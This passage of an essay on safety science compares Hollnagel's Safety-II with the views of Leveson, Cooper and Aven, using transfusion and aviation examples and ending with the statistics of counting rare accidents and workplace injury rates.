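The hospital might still choose a conventional remedy, such as a portable printer that produces a label only after the nurse has scanned the patient's wristband. This would constrain how the nurse works but leave the doctor free to phone ahead. The white paper states that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work", which is too sweeping for this case. Hollnagel's claim would be stronger if the only printer were at the far end of the corridor and the nurse had to leave a bleeding patient to use it.

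### How much the theory explains

In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel attributes to Safety-I a "hypothesis of different causes", the idea that successes and failures come about in different ways. He thinks they come about in the same way, so removing the causes of failure would also remove causes of success. He therefore considers it counterproductive to insist on compliance.

The ward example supports part of this, since labelling tubes at the desk contributed to both a quick transfusion and a wrong one. But something must also have differed between the two nights. Hollnagel's theory attributes the difference to the combination of adjustments. Managers could act on a combination by, for example, letting nurses label tubes at the desk when they have only one patient's samples and forbidding it when they have two patients'.

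The white paper also concedes that most adverse events are relatively simple, or that people can treat them as simple without serious consequences, and it considers the familiar methods adequate for these. It argues that the number of other cases is growing as work becomes more complex, but gives no figures for them. Its data show that airport traffic in fifteen European countries rose from about 4.9 million a year in 1978 to 13.3 million in 2008, but not that the people who run the airports understand them less well.

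Drew Rae, a co-host of the podcast The Safety of Work, distrusts this kind of argument. He says everyone with a new approach to sell claims that the world has become too complex for the old one. He adds that if the world were too complex to understand, the new approach would face the same difficulty. Hollnagel could reply that he asks managers to understand frequent, small-scale work, which people can observe every day, and not the whole system at once.

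Aviation is an awkward case for the theory. The 2013 paper calls air traffic management intractable and says that pilots, controllers and engineers achieve their very low accident rate because they can adjust their work. The health care edition lists aviation among the "tractable and well-engineered systems" in which people need to adjust only a little. It adds that airlines can cancel a flight in bad weather, while hospitals often cannot put off treating a patient. On that account, much of the airlines' safety record comes from good engineering, clear procedures and the freedom not to fly. Hospitals have a much higher failure rate, but their patients are already ill and they count much smaller harms than crashes, so the comparison does not prove that standardised work is safer. It still makes it hard to credit adjustment with most of the success without measuring its contribution, which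 neither paper does.

### Doing nothing, and everything going well

*Safer Systems* contains two arguments for Hollnagel's definition that do not depend on the theory of adjustment. One is the dialogue in which an academic advises an industrialist to avoid accidents by having his people do nothing. If safety were only the absence of accidents, an idle factory would be perfectly safe.

The dialogue is effective against a manager who pursues zero accidents as though nothing else mattered, but less effective against the conventional definition, because an idle factory is fairly safe. The industrialist wants both safety and production, and he can use a separate word for each. Official definitions also leave room for production. Hollnagel (2021), in *Is Safety Really Enough?*, a talk to British airline pilots, quotes an American standard under which a risk is acceptable once it is as low as reasonably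 practicable. An employer may stop reducing a risk when any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, and most factories would reach that point well before they had to close.

Hollnagel also argues from logic that, since something cannot fail and succeed at the same time, making sure that everything goes well means that nothing goes wrong. The reverse does not follow. Managers who work to increase acceptable outcomes will therefore get the same results as those who work to reduce unacceptable ones, but in a completely different way.

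The idle factory shows why the reverse does not follow, since nothing goes wrong there and nothing goes well either. Yet Hollnagel introduces the argument by calling the outcomes of actions binary. If every task had to end in success or failure, and none of a week's hundred tasks failed, all hundred would have succeeded and the reverse would follow. He needs a third possibility, such as a task that nobody carried out or one that achieved nothing and hurt nobody.

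Whether the argument holds in the direction he wants depends on what "goes well" means. The white paper says that things go right when everyday work "achieves its stated purposes". Achieving a purpose and avoiding harm are separate matters, as four transfusions can show:

| | Nobody comes to harm | Someone comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The patient receives the blood the doctor ordered | The patient recovers | The blood runs in too fast and strains the patient's heart |
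| The patient does not receive it | The ward postpones the transfusion and the patient copes without it | The delay allows a bleeding patient to die |

Work can achieve all its stated purposes while something goes badly wrong. A patient can receive a blood transfusion but come to harm because the blood runs in too fast. A courier can deliver every parcel on time but knock down a cyclist on the way. A quarry can meet its targets for years while the dust damages its workers' lungs.

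Hollnagel can avoid this by counting an outcome as acceptable only if nobody suffers unacceptable harm. His usual phrase, "intended and acceptable outcomes", allows that reading. The argument then holds, but only because the definition of success now includes the conventional requirement. Safety-II would require everything that Safety-I does, plus useful work.

If everything goes right, nothing goes wrong, but more things can go right without any reduction in harm. Suppose a hospital schedules 1,000 operations a year, of which 900 go well, 80 are cancelled late without hurting anyone, and 20 harm the patient. If the managers end the cancellations and those 80 operations go well, the number of acceptable outcomes rises to 980, while the number of harmed patients stays at 20. If the hospital then doubles in size with no other change, it will have 1,960 acceptable outcomes and 40 harmed patients.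 Using the proportion of acceptable outcomes would correct for the hospital's growth, but it would still show an improvement from ending the cancellations.

### Safety and productivity

The white paper claims that Safety-II resolves the possible conflict between safety and productivity. If safety means that work goes well, money spent on safety also improves the work. According to the paper, a manager who invests in safety under Safety-I and then has no accidents regards the money as an unnecessary cost. Under Safety-II, the manager can point to better everyday performance. This is appealing in the transfusion ward, because if nurses could label tubes quickly and correctly at the bedside, every transfusion would benefit, including the great majority in which nobody would have swapped the labels.

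Such investments are probably common, but they do not remove the conflict. A second bedside check may take a minute each time and prevent one death in many years, so it slightly slows nearly every transfusion for no visible benefit. The white paper also says that if accidents happen despite a Safety-II investment, people will again see the investment as justified. If investments count as justified whether or not accidents happen, nobody can use accidents to tell which ones were mistakes.

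Hollnagel's advice on what to study raises a similar difficulty. He tells managers to choose events by frequency rather than severity, because small, frequent events are easier to understand and change. Many small improvements to everyday work may add up to more than one large improvement to something rare. But a hospital that followed this advice strictly would spend a lot of time on late porters and very little on fatal transfusions, unless it already knew that the two were connected. The white paper guards against this by telling managers to stay alert to possible failures, including any work that does not achieve what people intended.

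### How Hollnagel has restated the view

Hollnagel has consistently said that Safety-II should not simply replace Safety-I. The white paper calls them complementary. The Flight Safety Foundation, an international organisation that promotes air safety, quotes him in its review of his 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II* as denying that they are "incompatible or conflicting views". But he has also been harsher about Safety-I. Rae says that the book explicitly calls it obsolete, and the 2013 paper says that any solution based only on Safety-I thinking "will make things worse". The health care edition, published two years later, changed this to "can make things worse".

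Over the same years, he shifted the emphasis from outcomes to abilities. By 2017, Hollnagel's slides define safety in nearly the words that the 2013 paper uses for resilience, as the ability to sustain required operations whether or not conditions are as expected. They name four potentials that an organisation needs:

- responding to threats and opportunities
- monitoring what happens inside and outside the organisation
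- learning from what goes right as well as from what goes wrong
- anticipating long-term changes in demands and resources

These potentials are also the subject of *Safety-II in Practice*, in which Hollnagel argues that resilient performance takes more than preventing accidents and incidents. The potentials make the definition more practical, since an organisation can ask how well it monitors its work before anything has happened, and he offers a set of questions for assessing them. They also move the definition away from the third formula, because an organisation with all four potentials could still have a bad year, and one without them could have a good year.

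In his 2021 talk to the pilots, Hollnagel went further and concluded that "safety is not enough". He argued that safety is only one part of how a system performs, and that managers cannot look after safety, quality, productivity and reliability separately. He also said that people can go in any direction if they only want to get away from something, but have to go in the right direction to reach something. This comparison is a little unfair to Safety-I, because managers can often tell from the cause of an accident what to change. For example, if patients slip on wet floors, hospital staff can dry the floors.

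Hollnagel's *From Safety to Safely* (2026, already out in 2025) replaces the noun with an adverb in its title. Sidney Dekker, who wrote one of its two forewords, reads this as a move from managing safety by its absence to managing an organisation's main work well and making sure that it can continue. The adverb suits the theory because it describes how people do something rather than a condition they possess. But the theory still needs to say what counts as safe. In everyday English, landing a plane safely differs from landing it punctually mostly because "safely" means that nobody got hurt. One part of the book is titled "The futility of accident investigation", which fits poorly with Hollnagel's earlier statements that Safety-I and Safety-II complement each other.

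In his most recent books, Hollnagel gives Safety-I and Safety-II new names. Hollnagel (2026), in *Decremental and Incremental Safety Cultures*, revisits them as a decremental approach, which tries to reduce what goes wrong, and an incremental one, which tries to increase what goes well. Hollnagel and Slater (2026), in *Incremental Safety Practices*, collect examples from several industries and propose "target centum", the goal that 100 per cent of work activities should go well, as the alternative to a target of zero accidents. By Hollnagel's own logic, however, nothing would go wrong in a workplace where everything went well, so any organisation that reached target centum would also have reached target zero.

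Robert Long, an Australian consultant who promotes a rival approach to risk, dismisses the change as marketing in *Creating Safety Beliefs for Markets, Products to Sell and Incremental Safety*, saying that Hollnagel has renamed Safety-II and added no new method. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues are far more favourable in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, but they too describe Safety-II largely as a language. They credit it with putting the ideas of resilience engineering into words that doctors and policymakers could use, and they acknowledge that its contrast with Safety-I is contested.

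This leaves some doubt about whether Safety-II is a new definition of safety or a new way of achieving the old one. In 2016, Hollnagel wrote that Safety-I and Safety-II both reduce unwanted outcomes but approach the task differently, and his 2021 argument from logic relies on the same idea. In *The illusion of safety*, a post on the pilots' internet forum PPRuNe, PEI_3721 (2026) quotes a writer who goes further. This writer wants to retire both labels and describes decremental and incremental safety as two approaches to one state, with "as few unexpected and unacceptable outcomes as possible". The passage reads as though Hollnagel wrote it, but the post does not name its author or give its original source, so it is not good evidence of his view.

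If the words are his, Hollnagel has given up the claim that Safety-II redefines safety. He would want the state that Safety-I describes, and acceptable outcomes would matter to safety as a means of reaching it. The theory of adjustment would be unaffected, because it concerns how people succeed at their work, whatever the result is called. The third formula could no longer define safety, so Hollnagel would have to justify it by showing that organisations with more acceptable outcomes harm fewer people.

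## Critics who keep harm in the definition of safety

If acceptable outcomes matter to safety only because they lead to less harm, defining safety by harm would be simpler. Hollnagel's main critics do this, but they disagree about what people should assess before any harm has happened. Leveson wants engineers to look for dangerous states of a system and design them out. Other critics want proof that a new approach lowers injury rates, or a judgement about the future that accounts for how little anyone may know.

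### Safety engineering before the accident

Leveson helped to edit the founding book of resilience engineering, so her dispute with Hollnagel is partly one within the field. She has spent 40 years in safety engineering, much of it in aerospace and defence, and does not recognise Safety-I in what she has seen. She accuses him of attacking a straw man and complains that he cites no engineers who hold the views he describes. In his 2014 book, Hollnagel writes that ordinary accident analysis and risk assessment assume that designers "have been able to foresee everything that can go wrong". Leveson replies that an engineer who believed this would put the risk at zero and have no reason to assess it. He also writes that engineers describe people's successes and failures in the same way as those of equipment. She answers that airlines would love to replace their expensive pilots with machines, and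 that engineers keep people in systems because people can vary what they do.

She is also surprised that his books barely mention hazards. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to a loss, which differs slightly from the definition in the machinery standards. People near a chemical plant come to harm only if the plant releases its chemicals, the wind carries them towards a town and somebody is in the way. The plant's designers cannot control the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard and try to prevent it. They can start before the plant is built.

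Engineers learned to work this way partly because waiting for accidents had become too expensive. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and pilots got most of the blame. Its ballistic missiles had no pilots, yet four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. Investigators found such serious faults that the Air Force retired the whole fleet in less than two years. The missile programmes led to an approach called System Safety, which requires engineers to look for hazards from the first design onwards. The Department of Defense made it compulsory for all development contracts in 1966.

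Safety engineers would rather remove a hazard than guard against it. In her 2026 paper on health care, Leveson gives the example of the tubes that bring medicine, oxygen and food to a patient. A hospital can buy tubes with connectors that do not fit each other, which makes a mix-up physically impossible. If that costs too much, it can require staff to check the tubes, which will prevent some mix-ups. Failing that, it can give staff a way to notice and undo a wrong connection before it seriously harms the patient. She adds that even medicine, which she considers unsystematic about safety, is not purely reactive, since hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before they introduce infection control.

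### A transfusion as a control loop

Leveson extended System Safety with a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, either a person or a computer, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also needs a model of the process, which is a set of assumptions about how it works and what state it is in. If the model is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even when every part is working. For example, the software on one spacecraft registered a landing during the descent and switched the engines off too early.

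A blood transfusion that runs in too fast and strains the patient's heart can serve as a small example:

| Part of the loop | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Controller | The nurse |
| Control actions | Starting the transfusion, setting its speed, stopping it |
| Controlled process | The flow of blood into the patient, and the patient's circulation |
| Feedback | Pulse, blood pressure, breathing, the display on the pump |
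| Process model | What the nurse believes about the patient's heart and the current flow |

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP. Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is harm to the patient, and the hazard is blood entering faster than the heart can cope with. They then draw the control loop and ask how each control action could be unsafe. An action can be dangerous because someone omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or not long enough. On the ward, this could mean that the nurse:

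- does not stop the transfusion when the patient becomes breathless
- sets a fast flow for a patient with a weak heart
- slows the flow only after fluid has collected in the patient's lungs
- keeps up a fast flow after the bleeding has stopped

Finally, the analysts ask why a competent nurse might do any of these things. The nurse may have the wrong idea of the patient because the diagnosis of heart failure is in another clinic's records. Or the nurse may have eight other patients and have last taken this one's pulse an hour ago. The second explanation leads to another loop, in which the ward manager is the controller, the staff rota is the control action and the nurses' complaints are part of the feedback. The hospital can identify remedies before any patient is injured, such as changing the rota or buying pumps that block a fast setting until someone has entered the patient's heart condition.

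Leveson also uses loops to explain how success can make an organisation more dangerous. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, successful launches had raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch. NASA's managers thought that routine flights needed less safety work, so they shrank or merged several safety groups. Accidents do not follow such cuts immediately, so the cuts seemed harmless and encouraged more of the same. A count of successful launches would have risen throughout this period.

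### Hazards in place of a count

Hollnagel asks how an increase in safety can be measured by counting fewer failures. Leveson answers that engineers do not try to measure it that way, because "Safety is not a measurement or count". If a nuclear weapon went off by accident, nobody would call that year safe just because two might have gone off. She defines safety as freedom from the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, and treats it as an ideal that engineers approach. She points out to those who prefer "acceptable" risk that few people would call their bank account secure if it had an acceptable number of break-ins a month.

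She agrees with Hollnagel that it is hard to persuade people to pay for safety when nothing happens. She proposes showing them which hazards the engineers have eliminated or controlled, and how. This is a good answer for a hospital that has bought incompatible connectors, because without waiting several years for evidence, its managers can demonstrate that one particular mix-up can no longer happen.

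The answer is weaker for a whole system. If analysts find forty ways for a transfusion to go wrong and the hospital controls all forty, its managers can report complete success, but a second team might find a forty-first. Comparisons between hospitals would also be misleading, since the one with more thorough analysts would list more hazards. Leveson accepts that engineers cannot foresee everything, and she wants organisations to keep checking during operation that the assumptions behind the analysis still hold. These checks reduce the problem, but nobody can tell from the list how many hazards it omits.

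### The evidence from aviation

Leveson's main evidence is the record of commercial aviation. In the 1950s and 1960s only about 20 per cent of Americans were willing to fly, and accident rates have since fallen a long way while traffic has grown. In the 2020 paper she credits a combination of measures, including backup systems, cockpits designed around the crew, regular inspection for metal fatigue, regulators, and schemes for reporting near misses. Airlines also investigate accidents very thoroughly, but she thinks they can concentrate on the few that remain because everything else has worked. In 2026 she contrasts aviation with American health care, where she sees limited progress since the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical error. She blames piecemeal efforts that focus on individual doctors and nurses, who have little control over how a hospital runs.

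Civil aviation's safety record is good evidence that people can make a dangerous activity very safe by anticipating hazards, but it is weaker evidence for STAMP. Leveson herself wrote in 2020 that civil aviation developed its methods in parallel with System Safety and independently of it, and that its designers assume component failures cause accidents, which is the assumption STAMP is supposed to replace. Hollnagel and his colleagues attribute the record partly to pilots and controllers who adjust their work. Airlines improved their engines, training, procedures and reporting over the same decades, so the falling accident rate cannot show how much any one of them contributed.

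Leveson's best evidence is an outcome count, which is also a little awkward. She does not contradict herself, because accident rates can test a method without defining its purpose. But she needs them to test her method as much as anyone else does.

Leveson describes an older case in which the cause is easier to identify. Between 1888 and 1894, 16,000 American railway workers died while coupling or uncoupling carriages. Managers blamed careless workers and said they could only tell them to take more care. In 1893 Congress required railways to fit automatic couplers, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent. Leveson takes this as a warning against any approach that concentrates on workers, whether on their mistakes or on their skill at avoiding danger. A researcher could have learned something useful by studying how experienced men coupled carriages without losing a hand, but the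 automatic couplers saved more lives than better technique was likely to.

### How much of Safety-I is a straw man

Leveson concedes that Safety-I somewhat resembles workplace safety, the field that protects employees from injury. She says this field separated from the safety of products and large systems at least 70 years ago, and that the two now have different training, regulators and methods. Workplace safety still has traces of behaviourist psychology, for example when a company rewards staff for wearing hard hats and punishes them for breaking rules. She thinks Hollnagel mistook workplace safety for the whole of safety.

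*Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) supports the idea that Safety-I describes real practice. It cites a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in twelve countries, most of whom checked compliance, wrote procedures, inspected workplaces and investigated accidents. The paper calls this way of working "centralized control", because a central authority decides what is safe and expects everyone to work to the plan. But its description of centralized control starts with hazard analysis, followed by physical and other controls on the hazards. So even writers who favour Safety-II do not portray existing practice as purely reactive. Hollnagel's description fits many departments that look after employees, but he was wrong to extend it to engineers who design aircraft and missiles.

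Provan and colleagues published their paper online in November 2019, before Leveson's critique, but their version of Safety-II avoids several of her objections. They define safety as a system's ability to perform its purpose "whilst preventing harm to persons", so a factory that meets its targets but injures its workers is not safe. In their approach, called guided adaptability, safety staff help people adapt safely when conditions change, while keeping the existing hazard analysis and controls. Provan and colleagues also explain why Safety-II can look like a rejection of those methods. Hollnagel, Woods, Leveson herself and others called for more attention to adaptability when central control was entrenched, so they stressed the contrast, and readers concluded that they had to choose between adaptability and control. The explanation is plausible, although the paper itself calls guided adaptability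 "diametrically opposed" to centralized control.

Provan and colleagues still disagree with Leveson about how far to rely on people. They hold that only people can adapt to a complex and changing world. Leveson replies that people can adapt only if the designers have given them accurate information, enough time to use it and some means of acting on it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the instruments stopped working. The highly trained operators tried to respond, but they could not see what the reactors were doing or do much about it.

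Leveson is less convincing when she says that investigators have no reason to study how work usually goes right. She says they already know, because engineers designed the brakes and instructors trained the pilots. One of her own hospital cases suggests otherwise. A nurse did not give a patient a medicine that was needed before an operation, and the patient was harmed as a result. The nurse had never given the medicine in similar cases, and this had never caused harm. But the type of operation was new to the hospital, nobody had told the nurse that it required the medicine, and the doctor was unsure whose job it was. To explain the omission, the investigators had to learn what the nurse normally did, as Hollnagel recommends. The case also supports Leveson's warning about success, because the earlier omissions had all ended well and made the habit look safe.

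### Cooper's demand for evidence

Hollnagel also has critics in workplace safety. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) finds no published evidence that Safety-II prevents injuries. He works for an American company, BSMS, and has long advocated behaviour-based safety, in which colleagues observe each other's work and give feedback. He criticises a group of approaches he calls the New View, which includes Safety-II, Sidney Dekker's Safety Differently, and Human and Organizational Performance, a movement that grew out of the American nuclear industry.

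Cooper takes twelve propositions from the New View's supporters and answers them from earlier research, without collecting new data. These are some of the main ones:

| New View proposition | Cooper's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety is the presence of positives | Measures of good safety processes rarely have a reliable link to injuries |
| An absence of accidents does not indicate safety | If staff report honestly, it is a good sign, and managers can check it |
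| Long accident-free periods precede serious accidents | Near misses and other warning signs occur in those periods |
| The New View recognises that actual work differs from planned work | Specialists in job and task analysis have studied the difference since the 1960s |
| Lean management makes risk control more effective | Lean methods can remove the spare capacity that an organisation needs in a crisis |

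For the proposition about positives, he points to the Australian construction industry, which has used "positive performance indicators" since 1994. These record what a company does to manage safety, and researchers have seldom been able to link them to injury rates. This is a fair warning to anyone who plans to replace accident counts with positive measures. However, the indicators mostly concern what managers do about safety, whereas Hollnagel is interested in how ordinary work succeeds, so their failure is not decisive evidence against Safety-II.

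Cooper's best argument rests on two literature reviews. One covered 472 publications on resilience engineering and, by his account, reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. The other covered 46 works on safety management and concluded that quantitative studies of resilience engineering's usefulness were "entirely missing". Older methods, such as incident investigation and safety management systems, have decades of research behind them, though he admits that some of it is weak. He says that to change his mind, researchers should compare more than thirty companies that have adopted the New View with similar ones that have not, using several years of data from before and after the change.

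Some of Cooper's other arguments are much weaker. In 2019, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work, or roughly four in 100,000. Cooper calculates that 125,000 would have died if only 99.9 per cent had come through unharmed, and presents the difference as a possible benefit of focusing on what goes wrong. His calculation shows that a very high success rate can conceal many deaths, but it does not explain why the actual number was lower, because the 99.9 per cent figure comes from the debate, not from the record of any country that had tried Safety-II.

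Cooper also compares a fishing industry under formal safety rules with deep-sea boats on which the skipper alone decides whether to keep fishing. Those skippers carry on as conditions worsen, and fatal incident rates halve when formal structures are in place. He calls this the clearest view yet of the two philosophies in action. But nobody had introduced Safety-II on the boats. A skipper under pressure to fill the hold is free to decide, but gets none of the support that Provan and colleagues want organisations to provide.

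Cooper's charge that the New View is circular has a similar weakness. He quotes a description of resilience engineering as working as close as possible to the boundary of failure, and argues that every failure will lead to new controls and so to the bureaucracy that the New View's supporters dislike. Provan and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse. They want organisations to monitor where safety margins are shrinking, and to give up some production when work gets too close to that boundary. Cooper also groups several approaches together, which lets him hold Hollnagel answerable for Dekker's call for "safety anarchists", although he notes that Hollnagel does not regard Safety-II as part of the New View.

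### Replies to the missing evidence

Supporters of Safety-II have mostly answered Cooper by describing its purpose. Sujan and colleagues write that Hollnagel's lasting contribution to patient safety is a new way of looking at it, rather than a fixed doctrine or set of prescribed interventions. They argue that his contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II, though contested, provoked doctors and policymakers to think again. Health care teams have since used FRAM in investigations and projects to improve care.

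This is a reasonable defence of a concept like "work-as-done", which doesn't need a controlled trial. But it is not enough for a hospital deciding whether its nurses should spend time in meetings about everyday work. Those meetings are an intervention, and researchers can test whether they improve patient outcomes.

Interest in Safety-II has grown despite the criticism. In Woltjer and Bergström (2026), *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety*, Bram Couteaux and Anthony Smoker count 12 journal articles that mentioned it in their title or abstract in 2012 and 100 in 2025. They say that articles and books on the subject rarely introduce empirical findings. In the same volume, Stéphane De Wolf describes how ICAO has begun to use both sides' methods. Its safety management manual now includes FRAM for the first time, and internal trials of STPA helped it revise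 its guidance on carrying lithium batteries. The articles and the manual suggest that people who do the work see less need to pick a side than the main authors do, but neither is evidence of fewer accidents.

Evidence is also lacking for part of the conventional approach. Provan and colleagues report no compelling evidence that employing safety professionals, most of whom work by centralized control, improves an organisation's safety. This weakens any claim that the conventional approach as a whole has been proven. The evidence for the two approaches is still unequal, because researchers have tested several conventional practices separately, and by 2020 Cooper could find no comparable tests of Safety-II.

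### Safety as a judgement about risk

Cooper relies on injury rates and Leveson on hazards. Leveson gives probability a small role because she thinks predictions belong to the concept of risk, not safety. Risk researchers object that anyone who calls an aircraft safe is already making a claim about its next flight. In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) remarks that the literature on Safety-I, Safety-II and Leveson's Safety-III deals with risk only to a limited degree. His earlier paper *What is safety science?* keeps the definition of safety as the absence of accidents.

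The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argue in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that if risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, safety is more than low risk. It also depends on how uncertain people are about the probability and the severity.

Suppose a hospital can choose between two infusion pumps, and the best estimate for each is one dangerous fault in 10,000 uses. The older pump's estimate is based on 100 faults in a million uses, and a conventional 95 per cent interval runs from about one in 12,000 to one in 8,000. The newer pump's estimate is based on one fault in 10,000 uses, and the interval runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. If a fault does the same harm in either case, the estimated risks are equal. On the philosophers' account the older pump is safer, because the hospital knows much more about it. The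 newer one might turn out to be far better, so a manager who cared only about the average would have no reason to choose between them, but most patients would probably prefer the pump with the longer record.

Some uncertainty does not show up in an interval. Leveson describes how nuclear engineers calculate a very low probability of an accident by assuming that safety barriers fail independently. If each of three barriers fails once in 100 times, all three should fail together once in a million. But if one flood can disable all three, the true figure may be nearly as high as the probability of the flood. She takes such problems as a reason to rely less on probabilities. A risk researcher would keep the one-in-a-million figure but state the assumption behind it and how much evidence supports that assumption.

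This approach largely avoids Hollnagel's problem of having nothing to measure. A year without accidents is one piece of evidence about the future, alongside tests, inspections and an understanding of how the equipment works, so there is still plenty to assess when there are no accidents. The disadvantage is that people have to judge safety rather than simply count it. Two competent experts with different knowledge can reach different conclusions about the same hospital, and a manager who needs a single figure for the annual report may find an injury rate more convenient.

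Provan and colleagues are closer to this view than Hollnagel's contrast suggests, because their definition of risk includes both uncertainty and the severity of possible harm. They worry about how organisations use a risk assessment once it is written. Staff, equipment and workload change while the document stays the same, and it can leave managers overconfident, which researchers call "probative blindness". Provan and colleagues want safety professionals to spend time with the people who do the work and to keep revising the assessment. This is compatible with the risk researchers' position, because what the professionals learn would count as new knowledge about the risk.

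### Where the camps part

Everyone in this dispute wants to act before anyone gets hurt, and everyone accepts that people have to adjust their work. The differences concern what the word "safety" covers and what would show that an organisation has it:

| | Does safety include useful work? | What people should assess |
|---|---|---|
| Hollnagel | Yes | Acceptable outcomes, and the ability to keep producing them |
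| Provan and colleagues | Yes, together with preventing harm | How people adapt, and whether safety margins are shrinking |
| Leveson | Only where stakeholders count its failure as a loss | Hazards, and the controls on them |
| Cooper | No | Injuries and incidents, with leading indicators alongside |
| Aven | No | Risk, including uncertainty |

Leveson and Hollnagel disagree less about the definition of safety than they seem to. Leveson lets stakeholders decide which losses matter, and engineers sometimes include a failed mission even if nobody is hurt. A ferry company could therefore list a cancelled crossing as a loss, and preventing cancellations would then be part of its engineers' safety work. If Hollnagel counts a crossing as acceptable only when no passenger is harmed, the two definitions cover mostly the same outcomes, although Leveson would still insist on naming each loss separately,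 so that punctuality could not offset a passenger's death.

They differ more over what evidence they would accept. Cooper will accept Safety-II only if it lowers injury rates, while Sujan and colleagues value it for changing how people think about their work. Leveson would accept a demonstration that a hazard can no longer occur, even if the accident rate is too low to show any difference.

The sharpest practical disagreement is about constraints on how people vary their work. Hollnagel objects to them, and Leveson defends them with the example of the locked cockpit door. Airlines lock the door to keep out hijackers, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep out his captain and flew the plane into a mountain. Leveson would still lock the door, because hijackers are the more likely danger.

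## How much counts of accidents can show

Hollnagel's claim that perfect safety leaves nothing to measure may be an objection to counting harm at all, or only a complaint that safe organisations have too little harm to count. More data would resolve only the complaint, and a little probability theory is enough to work out how much more is needed. The theory mostly supports the complaint that harm is too rare. More data does not solve the separate problems of poor reporting and counting the wrong kind of harm.

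### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that every operation, such as a flight or a blood transfusion, fails with the same probability p, and that one failure has no effect on the next. The chance that a single operation goes without a failure is 1 − p. The chance that n of them in a row do so is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An organisation with a clean record knows n and wants to know p. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, by which they mean less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

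p ≈ 3/n

When no failures have occurred in n trials, statisticians use the "rule of three", which treats 3/n as an upper limit on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher, at least one failure would have turned up at least 95 times in 100. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

To illustrate Safety-I, EUROCONTROL uses a failure probability of one in 10,000. A hospital with that failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 transfusions without a failure. If it does, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is about three in 10,000, so the record cannot exclude a rate almost three times the real one. A hospital needs about 30,000 transfusions without a failure before it can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below one in 10,000. If there is one failure, it needs about 47,000 to make the same claim, because the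 upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of transfusions.

Both assumptions are optimistic. If the hospital changed its labelling system halfway through, it has two shorter records instead of one long one. If all its infusion pumps share a fault that only a power cut would expose, thousands of transfusions on days with normal power provide little evidence about that fault. Real organisations therefore often know less than they would infer from 3/n, unless they also have evidence from tests and inspections.

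### A tenfold gain in air safety

Hollnagel and his colleagues doubted that the tenfold improvement SESAR wanted could be measured by counting failures. The worldwide count of all airline accidents is large enough to measure such a change, but the count of the worst accidents is much smaller. In 2012, Western-built jets had six hull losses (accidents that destroy an aircraft or leave it not worth repairing), or one for every 5 million flights. At that rate, the chance of 5 million flights without a hull loss is about 37 per cent. After a tenfold improvement, it would be about 90 per cent. A run of 5 million flights without a loss is therefore some evidence of an improvement, but it would happen more than a third of the time without one.

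More flights separate the two possibilities, especially if analysts do not insist on a perfect record:

| Flights | Result that would count as an improvement | Chance of this result if nothing has changed | Chance if flying is ten times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | No losses | 37% | 90% |
| 15 million | No losses | 5% | 74% |
| 25 million | At most one loss | 4% | 91% |

Fifteen million flights with no losses would be convincing evidence of an improvement, but even if the improvement were real, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one loss in that many flights. Counting 25 million flights and allowing one loss gives a good test. The world's Western-built jets made that many flights in about ten months of 2012, but an airline with 100,000 flights a year would need 250 years.

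Smaller gains take longer to detect. If flying became only twice as safe, analysts would need about 100 million flights to show it. They would expect 20 losses in that many flights at the old rate and 10 at the new one. Twelve or fewer losses would be fairly good evidence of the improvement, since the chance of so few would be 4 per cent if the rate had not changed and 79 per cent if it had halved.

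SESAR is also harder to judge than aviation as a whole, because it covers only European air traffic management. If air traffic management contributes to one hull loss in ten, analysts who counted only those losses would need 250 million flights for the same test. The airports of fifteen European countries handled 13.3 million aircraft movements in 2008, so this would take nearly 20 years even if every movement were a separate flight. Brooker (2007), in *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, called such targets extremely demanding and wrote that decision-makers had to assess safety on "statistically incomplete evidence". SESAR's planners also wanted to triple capacity. If traffic tripled and the accident rate fell tenfold, accidents would fall only to three-tenths of their previous number, so that count alone would understate the gain.

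Hollnagel is right on this point about a single airline, and probably about European air traffic control, but the reason is practical. The calculation still works when the count is zero.

### Injury rates at work

Companies that rarely have a death can count lesser injuries instead. American employers have done so for about 50 years with the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR. An injury or illness is recordable if it comes from work and needs more than first aid, or if it leads to loss of consciousness, days off, lighter duties or a change of job. The rate is:

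TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a total recordable incident rate of 1.0 means that roughly one worker in a hundred has a recordable injury each year. Companies use this rate to choose contractors and assess managers, and often quote it to two decimal places.

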